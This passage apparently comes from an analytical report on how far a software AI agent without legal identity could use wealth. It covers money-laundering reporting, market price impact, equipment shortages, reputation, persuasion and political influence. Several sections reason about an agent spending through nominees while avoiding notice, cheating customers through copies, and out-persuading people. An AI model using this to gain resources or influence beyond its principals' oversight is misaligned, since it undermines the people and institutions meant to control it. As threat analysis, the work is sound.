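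A bank applies the cash limit to a customer's total for the day across all branches and accounts (Accounting Today, *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*). Congress has never adjusted the system for inflation, and $10,000 in 1970 would be worth roughly $80,000 today. In July 2026 lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director to raise the limit (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported in September that the Treasury was working on higher thresholds that would take account of how long a bank has known its customer. A nominee with a new account would presumably benefit least.

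An agent that keeps its money in stablecoins handles no cash, so suspicious-activity reports matter more to it. A bank must file one if it suspects that a transaction involves the proceeds of crime, or if the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and is unusual for that customer. The bank generally has 30 days to file and may not tell the customer. Cryptocurrency exchanges have a similar duty for transactions of $2,000 or more. A retired electrician who receives $500,000 from an exchange and spends it on servers could easily prompt a report, even if all the money is legal.

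Some large purchases escape these duties. FinCEN has postponed until January 2028 a rule that would make investment advisers report suspicious activity. In 2024 it also wrote a rule requiring reports, from March 1, 2026, on homes that companies and trusts buy without a mortgage. A federal court in Texas struck that rule down on March 19, ruling that it exceeded FinCEN's powers (Gibson Dunn, *FinCEN’s Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule Vacated Nationwide*, 2026). FinCEN appealed on May 11 (Raymond and Graham, *FinCEN Residential Real Estate Rule on Hold*, 2026). An August decision made American companies' exemption from ownership reports permanent, and the accounting firm BDO still listed the home-purchase rule as out of force after that. A company can therefore pay for a house by bank transfer without telling FinCEN who is behind the purchase, although the bank that sends the money may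 know.

### Purchases that require a public name or a waiting period

Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares generally has five business days to tell the SEC. Buyers who don't qualify for a shorter form must report their name, where the money came from and what they plan to do. A buyer can therefore hold up to $100 million of shares in a company worth $2 billion without reporting, but only $10 million in one worth $200 million.

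Disclosing a large purchase before it is complete can make the rest more expensive. Twitter's shares rose 27% on April 4, 2022, the day Elon Musk revealed that he had bought about 9% of the company. The SEC sued him in January 2025, alleging that he had reported his stake 11 days late and saved at least $150 million on shares he bought in the meantime. Musk had legal identity, and the disclosure rule applied to him because of the size of his stake.

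For a large acquisition, the buyer must also name its ultimate parent, and someone must certify the filing. The authorities can ask for more information, which extends the wait, and can go to court to stop the deal. A nominee who signed as the buyer would be formally stating who controls the purchase, and officials could question him about it.

Foreign investment rules can undo a purchase long after the buyer has paid. The Chinese company Kunlun bought a majority of the dating app Grindr in 2016 and the rest in 2018. American officials then objected to Kunlun's control of users' personal data, and the company sold the app in 2020. As with export controls, nobody could tell whether these rules applied to an agent with no known owner.

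### How often anyone follows up

Reports are far more common than investigations. Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In the most quoted estimate, about 4% of more than 640,000 suspicious-activity reports from 2017 led to any follow-up from law enforcement. That estimate comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks.

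If that share still applied, about 192,000 of the 2025 reports would lead to some follow-up and 4.6 million would not. The estimate is old, and its publisher wants lighter duties for banks. It probably also misses some uses of the reports, because investigators can read them in FinCEN's database without contacting the banks that filed them. Authorised users searched that database 63.9 million times in 2025.

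Cash reports attract little more attention. In a June letter described by Orrick (2026), two members of Congress cited a GAO finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of them. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) counted roughly 167 million such reports over ten years.

FinCEN reports that 88.6% of the cases opened by the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators in 2025 had at least one bank filing linked to the main suspect. But only 11.7% began with a filing. Investigators mostly use these filings to learn more about people they already suspect.

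The FBI's figures fit this pattern. Reports of suspicious activity or large cash transactions were linked to 38.8% of its active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism. About 20,000 suspicious-activity reports concerned people under investigation in the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists, compared with 4.8 million filed that year. These numbers don't measure how many reports proved useful, because other agencies use the reports too, but they suggest that much of the material is never connected to a case.

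An agent could therefore spend money through a nominee for years while the nominee's bank filed reports that no investigator read. Once someone suspects the nominee, an investigator can ask nearly 14,000 financial institutions, through FinCEN, to look for his accounts and transactions. In 2025 the authorities made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and organisations, and the institutions found 64,259 matches. Because the institutions search for a name, they may find everything the nominee did without learning anything about the agent that paid him.

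More purchases also give the authorities more chances to notice. If each report had a 4% chance of follow-up, independently of the others, ten reports would give a 34% chance of at least one follow-up and fifty would give 87%. Several reports about the same person probably attract attention faster than these figures suggest, while the authorities may never link reports about unconnected nominees.

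Nobody has good data on how many crimes the system prevents. The GAO has said federal agencies need a consistent way to track the outcomes of their work against illicit finance. Anthony (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, accuses FinCEN of breaking the law by withholding figures that would allow a proper evaluation.

Scrutiny may affect an agent more through banks than through the police. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, almost all on TD Bank for failing to control money laundering. A bank risks such a penalty if it misses a crime, but seldom suffers for filing an unnecessary report or closing a harmless customer's account. It can therefore end a nominee's access to the banking system without anyone establishing that he did something wrong.

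### The square-root law of price impact

Even a buyer whom no official questions can push up the price of what it is buying. A large order uses up the cheapest offers, and the buyer must then pay more to attract further sellers. In financial markets, this price impact roughly follows a formula known as the square-root law:

I = Yσ√(Q/V)

- *I* is the average rise in price by the end of the purchase, as a share of the starting price.
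- *Y* is a constant, usually close to 1, that differs somewhat between markets.
- *σ* (sigma) is the daily volatility, a measure of how much the price normally moves in a day.
- *Q* is the amount the buyer purchases.
- *V* is the amount that all traders together normally trade in a day.

A purchase ten times as large moves the price only about three times as far, because the square root of ten is about 3.2. The same formula applies to sales, which lower the price.

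The most thorough test is Sato and Kanazawa's *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024). Many earlier studies relied on the records of a single investment firm, which might not trade like everyone else. The operator of the Tokyo Stock Exchange gave the two Kyoto University physicists records of all orders from January 2012 to November 2019, with identifiers that let them follow each trader.

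Large investors usually divide an order into many small ones. Sato and Kanazawa therefore treated a trader's successive purchases of a stock on the same day as one order, which ended when the trader sold, and did the same for successive sales. For each stock, they then compared the size of these orders with the price movement and estimated the exponent, the power to which Q/V must be raised to fit the data. A square root corresponds to an exponent of 0.5.

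The average exponent across 2,299 datasets was 0.489, or 0.500 after Sato and Kanazawa corrected for a small bias in the method. Of these datasets, 942 came from the years before a change in the exchange's trading system and 1,357 from the years after it. The exponents for individual stocks had a standard deviation of 0.071. To test whether the stocks differed, Sato and Kanazawa simulated a market in which every stock followed the law exactly. Chance alone produced a standard deviation of 0.062, so most of the variation in the real data was probably noise. The exponent was also close to one half for the 1,293 most active traders, whatever their strategies.

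The Tokyo data cover one exchange, but Sato and Kanazawa list earlier studies that found exponents between 0.4 and 0.7 in American, European, Korean and other markets. A study of a million bitcoin orders between 2011 and 2013 found 0.5, which suggests that the law also applies to at least one asset that a software agent can hold by itself.

The constant *Y* averaged 0.84 across the Tokyo stocks, with volatility measured as the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices. Setting it to 1 is accurate enough for rough examples:

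| Daily volatility | Daily volume | Purchase | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $500 million | $50 million | 0.6% |
| 2% | $500 million | $500 million | 2% |
| 8% | $1 million | $50 million | 57% |

In a busy market, price impact hardly limits what a rich agent can buy. The agent pays less than the final price on most of its purchase. If the price rises along the same curve as the order progresses, the average extra cost is two thirds of the final impact. The $50 million purchase in the first row then costs about $210,000 more than at the starting price, and the $500 million purchase about $6.7 million more.

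### Where the formula stops working

The 57% in the last row is an extrapolation beyond the data, not a forecast. Sato and Kanazawa counted only orders within a single day, so no order in their data could be larger than that day's trading. The $500 million purchase already equals a normal day's volume, and the $50 million purchase in the thin market is fifty times the daily volume. Sato and Kanazawa also left out days when the exchange's limits on price movements took effect, although a purchase this large might well trigger those limits.

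The formula also assumes that the buyer can complete the order. In a market that trades $1 million a day, owners may not be willing to sell $50 million worth near the current price. Some would hold out for more as soon as they noticed a determined buyer. The price might double or rise tenfold, or the buyer might get only part of what it wanted. A calculation based on ordinary trading cannot predict which would happen.

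The agent would probably disturb the price much less if it bought slowly. At a tenth of each day's volume, it would need 500 trading days, or about two years, to spend the $50 million. Other traders might still notice a buyer that never stopped, and the agent would have to keep its money and machines safe for those two years.

The same problem affects an agent whose wealth consists of an obscure token. The millions reported in headlines about Truth Terminal were calculated by multiplying the number of tokens by the latest price, which the next buyer might pay for only a few of them. If an agent holds tokens worth $50 million by that measure and $1 million of them trade each day, it cannot quickly exchange them for anything close to $50 million of bitcoin, and it may be much poorer than that figure suggests.

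The prices of goods that aren't traded on an exchange can react even more when the buyer is known. In the 1960s Walt Disney's company bought some 27,000 acres near Orlando, Florida, through companies with unrelated names. Land prices jumped after a local newspaper identified the buyer in October 1965. Concealment helped Disney buy cheaply, and an unidentified buyer has the same advantage until someone notices that one customer is behind all the orders. But Disney's companies could legally own the land, which a software agent without legal identity cannot do.

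### Goods with no spare supply

A buyer willing to pay any price still has to wait for goods that do not yet exist. The companies building data centres for AI are among the richest customers in the world, yet they have had to wait for several products.

A shortage can make the identity of the customer more important, since a manufacturer with too little to sell will favor the companies it expects to deal with for years. Memory chips are one example. SK Hynix, a large South Korean producer, said in October 2025 that customers had already claimed all the memory it would make in 2026. In December its American rival Micron said it could supply only half to two thirds of what several important customers wanted. Micron also announced that it would stop selling Crucial-brand memory to consumers so that it could serve larger customers.

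Power equipment takes longer. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in mid-2025 that American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large power transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity between the grid and a big user. At that average, a buyer who ordered then could expect delivery in late 2027. The average wait for transformers that connect power stations to the grid was 144 weeks.

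Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity, but gas turbines are scarce too. In December 2025 GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, expected to finish the year with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts of turbines. It planned to increase production to about 20 gigawatts a year by mid-2026, and at that rate the backlog would take four years to fill. It had sold its production through 2028 and had less than 10 gigawatts left for 2029. A new customer in late 2026 would probably have to wait until about 2030, unless an earlier customer gave up its place.

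A shortage of one product can also make another useless. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company could end up with AI chips in storage because it lacked buildings with enough power to run them. An agent that managed to buy a warehouse full of chips would have the same problem, and the chips would lose value while it waited for an electrical transformer.

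### How quickly high prices bring more supply

Economists would expect these shortages to shrink, because high prices encourage existing manufacturers to expand and new ones to enter the market. Both are happening. GE Vernova plans to produce 24 gigawatts of turbines a year by 2028, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries has said it will double its capacity. Boom Supersonic, a company founded to build passenger jets, announced in December 2025 that it would sell turbines based on its engine design. The data centre developer Crusoe ordered 29 of them.

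None of this produces equipment immediately. Boom planned its first deliveries for 2027. Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million transformer factory in Virginia in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. Micron began building a memory factory in Idaho in 2023 and expects its first output in mid-2027. Manufacturers also hesitate to expand, because a factory that takes four years to build may open after the boom has ended. By Wood Mackenzie's estimate, power transformer prices rose 77% between 2019 and 2025, yet buyers were still waiting more than two years.

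A very rich buyer can outbid the others even when total supply is limited. Suppose a developer has reserved a turbine for 2028, expects to earn $40 million a year from it and could get another in 2030. It might give up its place for a little over $80 million. The agent would then get a turbine in 2028 instead of 2030, and the developer would wait. But the reservation is a contract with the manufacturer, which may have to approve the transfer and will want to know who is taking over the payments. The agent would need a company or a nominee to hold the contract, and the turbine would also need a site, a gas supply and permits.

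An agent with smaller needs can avoid the queue by renting. A few hundred processors are a tiny part of the world's computing power, and a cloud company that accepts the agent's money can supply them from machines it already owns. Shortages become a serious obstacle when an agent wants enough processors to rival a large AI company. At that scale, it is also harder for the agent to remain one small customer among many, because it would need capacity that the cloud company had promised to others.

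An agent might also be more patient than a human investor, since software can run indefinitely and has no career or retirement to think about. But a four-year wait still gives issuers, creditors and investigators more time to interfere with its money, and gives a nominee more time to leave with the deposit.

### The Hunt brothers and the silver market

Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, met official resistance and limited supply when they tried to buy an enormous amount of silver. According to the SEC's *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), the Hunt family and related companies held more than 195 million ounces by the end of 1979. Reported U.S. stocks were about 340 million ounces, and estimated world stocks were 1.3 billion.

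About half of the family's position was in futures, contracts to buy silver at an agreed price on a later date. A buyer of futures puts down only a deposit, called margin. At the end of 1979, $30,000 was enough for a contract on silver worth more than $170,000. The Hunts also borrowed against the silver they already owned.

The price of silver was below $10 an ounce before August 1979, reached $34.45 at the end of December, and peaked above $50 on January 17, 1980. The market also became less able to absorb large orders. The average daily swing in the price grew from about 1.2% in August to 9% in January, while trading volume fell substantially. Under the square-root law, the greater volatility alone would make an order of the same size move the price 7.5 times as far, and the lower volume would add to this.

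The Hunts may not have caused most of the rise in silver's price. Gold also reached a record in January 1980, amid high inflation and international crises. According to SD Bullion's *1980 Hunt Brothers Silver Bailout & Scapegoating*, Jeffrey Christian, who covered the silver market at the time, estimated that the brothers added no more than about $1 an ounce. SD Bullion is a dealer with an interest in silver's reputation, and Christian's figure seems low for buyers who held so much of the metal. The exchanges' reaction is much better documented than the Hunts' effect on the price.

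By the end of December, the Hunts and another group of traders owned more than half of the silver that sellers could use to fulfil contracts in the warehouses of COMEX, the main American metals exchange. The same traders also had contracts for March delivery equal to 122% of the silver in those warehouses (Berkovitz, 2010, *Speculative Position Limits and Metals*). If the traders had all insisted on delivery, the sellers would have had to find metal elsewhere.

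The Chicago Board of Trade had limited the size of traders' positions in October. On January 7, COMEX used its emergency powers to set a limit of 2,000 contracts, or 10 million ounces, across all delivery months. The Hunts had contracts for about 87 million ounces with just six of their brokers. COMEX restricted buyers rather than wait for high prices to bring in more metal, explaining that despite the rapid rise in price, "the deliverable supply of silver has not yet responded".

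On January 21, according to SD Bullion, COMEX went further and accepted only orders that closed existing positions, so no amount of money could buy a new silver contract there in the ordinary way. Meanwhile, high prices led households to sell old silver coins and tableware for refiners to melt down. By the end of January the price had fallen to about $34.

Falling prices forced the Hunts to put up more margin, and they borrowed heavily to pay it. Silver fell from $29.75 on March 10 to $10.80 on March 27. By March 26 the brothers had stopped paying their brokers, several of which faced large losses. The Hunts survived by taking out a $1.1 billion loan and giving up Arctic oil interests to settle another debt. The Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80* put the two brothers' losses at more than $1 billion. In 1989 Bunker Hunt agreed to a $10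 million penalty and a ban on trading commodities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$10-Million Fine Levied on Nelson Bunker Hunt* (1989).

COMEX also changed its rules in a way that helped the Hunts' side. On March 26, after the broker Bache asked for relief, it cut margin requirements by a third, which freed about $80 million for Bache. The SEC's staff criticised exchanges' power to help particular firms in this way. A customer whom nobody at the exchange could identify would have much less chance than a large broker of getting such help in a crisis.

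The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, later required exchanges to limit large positions more generally, reasoning that "the capacity of the market is not unlimited". From 1992 it let exchanges replace some fixed limits with a rule that a trader whose position exceeds a set level must explain its strategy if the exchange asks, and stop buying if the exchange orders it to.

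An agent that bought silver with its own money would avoid the Hunts' worst mistake, because nobody can demand more margin from a buyer without debts. It would probably have to use its own money anyway, since brokers lent to the Hunts largely because of the family's reputation for wealth. But it would still have to stop buying futures when the exchange changed the rules. If it bought metal instead, it would need someone to store the bars, and it could not sell 195 million ounces without driving down the price.

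## Trust, consent and legitimacy

Scarcity or a missing licence can stop a purchase, but neither explains why nobody can buy a friend. The philosopher Michael Sandel (2013) distinguishes things money cannot buy, such as friends, from things it can buy but perhaps should not, such as kidneys. A bought kidney works as well as a donated one if it matches the patient.

People who oppose a market in kidneys need a moral argument. Poverty can leave a seller with little real choice, and putting a price on something can corrupt the way people value it, as Sandel thinks a market in children for adoption might. Such arguments may justify a ban, but people still sell kidneys on the black market. An agent faces a limit that no higher price can overcome only where payment destroys the good itself, as with friendship.

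An honest verdict and a fairly won office, both close to items on Michael Walzer's list, also stop being honest or fair when somebody buys them. But the buyer may not care, because a defendant who bribes the judge still goes free, and an agent that wants a permit may be satisfied with one obtained corruptly.

In the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service, bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television channels, and kept records of the bribes. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido used those records in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) and found that he paid channel owners about 100 times as much as he paid judges and politicians. The bribes helped President Alberto Fujimori stay in power for years. In September 2000 a channel broadcast a video of Montesinos bribing a congressman, and Fujimori lost office two months later. Montesinos also had the power of the state,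 and the people he paid knew what he could do to them, whereas an unidentified agent would have only money.

A Cato Institute review of Sandel's book objects that love and friendship are long-term exchanges too, since few people keep giving to someone who returns nothing. An agent might then earn a friend by behaving well for years, but a poor agent can do that as easily as a rich one.

### When payment reduces consent

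In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village near a proposed nuclear waste site (*The Cost of Price Incentives*, 1997). When interviewers asked residents whether they would accept the site, 50.8% said yes. Acceptance fell to 24.6% when the interviewers added that parliament would pay every resident compensation, in amounts ranging from about $2,200 to $6,500 per year. The interviewers then offered more to those who had refused, and only one person changed their mind.

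Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explain the fall as "crowding out". Some residents had been willing to accept the site out of civic duty, but the offer of money turned that duty into a deal they did not like. Payment makes acceptance more attractive but weakens the original motive, so support falls if the second effect is larger.

The survey offer was hypothetical. The village later approved the project with real compensation on offer, but voters in the surrounding canton of Nidwalden rejected it in 1995.

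Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, asked 6,568 German households how they would vote in a hypothetical referendum on new overhead lines nearby. They varied the compensation at random. Some households would receive the money themselves, while for others it would go to the community for nature conservation. The table shows the share voting for the lines.

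| Compensation per household per year | Paid to the household | Paid to the community |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| €100 | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| €250 | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| €500 | 64.4% | 67.7% |

Support fell by a statistically significant amount only when the household was offered €100 or €250. Each drop was about five percentage points, compared with 26 in Switzerland, and the effect was no longer detectable when the researchers left out city residents, who are unlikely to live beside a new line. Still, no offer clearly increased support.

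Among people who voted against the lines despite being offered compensation, only 10% said the offer was too low, while about 37% took the offer itself as a bad sign. If compensation makes people wonder what is wrong with a project, an offer from a buyer nobody can identify would probably make them more suspicious.

Other experiments found that payment helps. Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022), in *Nuclear waste in my backyard*, found that people were less willing to accept nuclear power if the waste might be stored near them, but that economic incentives reduced this reluctance. Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives to Vaccinate*, reported that a guaranteed $20 raised vaccination by 13 percentage points in the short run and 9 in the long run, without making people less willing to get later vaccines. A Swedish study also found no unintended harm from vaccine payments.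 Florian Schneider, who worked on it, cautioned in a University of Zurich article that the data came from a rich country and a moderate payment, so very large sums might have a different effect.

These results are compatible because a vaccine protects the person who takes it, whereas a waste site burdens its neighbours for everyone else's benefit. An agent that wanted a village to accept a noisy data centre would be more like the waste site's developer. Money might still persuade the village, but a bigger offer would not necessarily produce more consent.

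### Reputation as something to lose

Trust between traders is easier to calculate, because it depends partly on what each would lose by cheating. Suppose a data seller makes a profit of π = $100 a month from a regular customer who would leave for good after being cheated. The seller values a dollar next month at δ = 0.99 dollars today. Its future dealings with this customer are then worth

πδ + πδ² + πδ³ + … = πδ / (1 − δ) = $9,900

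If the customer pays $1,000 in advance for a large order, the seller could keep the money and deliver nothing. It would gain $1,000 but lose $9,900, so even a purely selfish seller stays honest.

Now suppose the seller is a software agent whose identity has only an 80% chance of surviving each month, because its operator might switch it off or it might lose the secret key that customers recognise. Future income is worth less to a seller that may not be there to collect it, so δ falls to 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792. The value of future dealings falls to about $381, so the agent would gain more by stealing the $1,000. Its identity would need at least a 92% chance of surviving each month for honesty to be more profitable.

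A human trader's legal identity and debts normally outlast any one business. But an agent's identity can end without warning, and customers who understand this have less reason to trust it, even if it intends to deliver.

### Copies and new names

An agent can also abandon an identity deliberately. If the data seller could cheat, take a new name and return to the same income after three months without sales, cheating would cost it only those three months' profit, or about $294. Even if the seller expects to operate for decades, its bad reputation would affect it only while it used the old name.

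In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem among people online, using a model in which strangers meet in random pairs and each cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. When names are permanent, everyone can safely cooperate with newcomers and punish known cheats. When players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer, and this rule no longer works.

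Nobody can distinguish honest newcomers from cheats returning under new names, so the usual solution is to treat all newcomers badly until they have proved themselves. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". They prove that if a few players are malicious or make mistakes, no stable arrangement in a large group achieves significantly more cooperation than this one.

The dues that newcomers pay can be small. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues had an experienced dealer sell matching lots of old postcards under his established name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more when they saw the established name. But postcards are cheap, and eBay knew who the dealer was. An agent asking for $50,000 in advance could have to offer a much larger discount, or find no customers.

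Copying makes an agent's reputation a weaker safeguard. Fifty copies can take fifty $1,000 orders at once under one name and then cheat every customer, gaining $50,000 while losing only one reputation. A customer who had a good experience with one copy also cannot be sure that the next has the same instructions, or that the original operator still controls the key.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that trade on blockchains. In its model, an agent can keep working honestly, or take part of the money its customers have entrusted to it and start again from a weaker position. A better reputation increases both the agent's future income and the amount it can steal. In 2015, for example, the operators of Evolution, a hidden market for illegal goods, disappeared with bitcoin worth about $12 million that customers had left with the site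 because they considered it reliable.

A public record of past deals helps only if it is accurate. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents might erase or falsify their records if nobody builds a robust system for keeping them. An agent could also use many names to write favourable reviews of itself.

### What a deposit can repair

An agent can compensate for a weak reputation by putting money at risk. If the data seller's future dealings are worth $381, a deposit of slightly more than $619 makes it unprofitable to steal the $1,000, provided the customer receives the deposit after a theft. If fifty copies take orders under the same name, they still have only one reputation to lose, so their deposits must total more than $49,619, nearly the full value of the orders.

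A rich agent can afford to post deposits, so money can replace a good deal of trust in ordinary trade. But Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits make honest business more expensive too. They can also change how much effort an agent puts into its work.

Like escrow, a deposit works only if somebody can establish whether the agent broke its promise. It also covers losses only up to the amount deposited. A hospital would be unwise to give an unidentified agent its patients' records against a $50,000 deposit, because a leak could do far more damage than that and might never be traced to the agent.

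Friedman and Resnick propose two other remedies. A market can charge an entry fee for every new name, which discourages cheats from returning but also excludes honest people who cannot afford it. Or a trusted organisation can give each person one permanent pseudonym per market, which hides their real name but makes a bad record hard to escape. This depends on the organisation knowing that an applicant has not applied before, which is feasible for humans with birth records, but a copied agent could apply repeatedly.

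### Trust when people know that AI is involved

Knowing that AI is involved can reduce trust even when nobody has cheated. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments in which participants consistently placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI in their work. Students, for example, trusted a professor about 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading. Rewording the disclosure did not remove the effect, which was weaker but still present among participants who liked technology.

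Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a lack of legitimacy, meaning that people don't see the way of working as proper and socially accepted. Legitimacy depends partly on custom, so the effect could shrink as AI becomes normal. Hiding AI use is also risky, because trust fell further when someone else exposed it than when the user admitted it.

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), by Fabian Dvorak, Regina Stumpf and colleagues, reports experiments on how people treat humans who use AI, not independent agents. About 3,550 people played short games for money in which they could share, trust or cooperate. They did all three less when they knew that ChatGPT was making the other player's decisions. The researchers found no such reaction when players were unsure whether they faced a person or ChatGPT.

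Customers can react the same way. *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), by Xueming Luo and colleagues, covers sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that did not say it was a machine sold as well as the company's proficient staff. When it said so at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers hung up sooner and considered the bot less knowledgeable, although its script was the same. People have since become far more used to talking to AI, so the effect may now be smaller.

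A company can make up for some of this distrust, as Andon Labs did by guaranteeing its shop staff's wages, but an agent with no principal has no one to give such a guarantee.

### Winning support without buying it

An agent may be able to persuade people whose support it could not buy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Each chatted by text with online participants, who then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the same charity. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

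AI also beat elite debaters at changing views on British policy. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were bad at noticing false claims, so an agent would not need to be accurate to be convincing.

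This is strong evidence that an agent can win support through conversation alone. But the participants did not know whether they were talking to an AI, and they gave to an established charity, not to the AI, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have sent money to an unidentified agent's wallet. Hackenburg and colleagues note that studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive, which seems to conflict with the experiments on disclosure. The results may differ because a reader can judge an argument without relying on its author, whereas a customer who pays in advance has to rely on the seller.

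The effects also faded. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the donors' group a new bonus and could no longer detect any effect on giving. The shift in policy views, measured on a 100-point scale, fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

Money could help the agent find an audience. The study paid participants about £12 an hour, so a policy conversation of median length, 14 minutes, cost about £2.80. At that rate, 100,000 conversations would cost £280,000. Some months later, those people's agreement with one policy would be about two points higher. An agent might find people who would listen for free, but it would have to get past the identity checks on messaging platforms and hold people's attention.

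### What campaign spending achieves

Candidates who spend more tend to win, but donors also prefer candidates who already look likely to win. To isolate the effect of spending, the economist Steven Levitt examined American congressional races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994), he found that an extra $100,000 changed the result by only a fraction of a percentage point.

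Experiments also suggest that campaign methods have little effect on voters' choices. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck combined 59 experiments in *The small effects of political advertising* (2020) and found that seeing an advertisement moved voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points on average. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that visits, calls and mail had no effect on voters' choice of candidate.

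Michael Bloomberg spent over $1 billion of his own money on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries and won only American Samoa. In 2025 Elon Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and their candidate lost by about ten points.

Campaign spending can decide a close election even if it moves the vote by only a fraction of a point, and it matters more when voters know little about the candidates or the question. The ride-hailing companies that paid for California's Proposition 22 campaign got the law they wanted, though their service was also popular.

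Money is better at getting a politician's attention. In another experiment by Kalla and Broockman, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All of these members had donated to campaigns, but the group disclosed this in only some of its requests. When it did, members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend.

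An agent without legal identity would find it hard to use this advantage openly. An American federal campaign may not keep an anonymous cash donation above $50. Federal law also forbids giving in someone else's name, so a nominee who passed the agent's money to a candidate would commit an offence. The agent could instead give to one of the non-profit groups that can campaign without publishing their donors' names. But a secret donor gets less access, because a politician can't reward a donor without knowing who it is.

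### Popularity and the right to decide

Persuading people, being popular with them and having the right to decide for them are different forms of influence. In Switzerland, the waste site's developer persuaded the village of Wolfenschiessen, but the canton had the right to decide and rejected the site. Truth Terminal's large online following helped make it rich but gave it no authority over anyone.

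A few people have tried to give AI systems public office. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. Officials put Miller on the ballot, not the chatbot, and he received 327 votes, about 3%. If he had won, he would have held the legal power and could have ignored VIC's advice.

Albania went further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional, and the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating the system. Any authority Diella has comes from an office that Albanians already recognise, and a later prime minister could take that authority away.

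An agent can have power without holding an office. If a mayor relies on its advice about every contract, the agent may get most of the decisions it wants without money or a legal identity. But it has to keep persuading her, a court can overturn her decisions, and voters can replace her with someone who does not listen to it.
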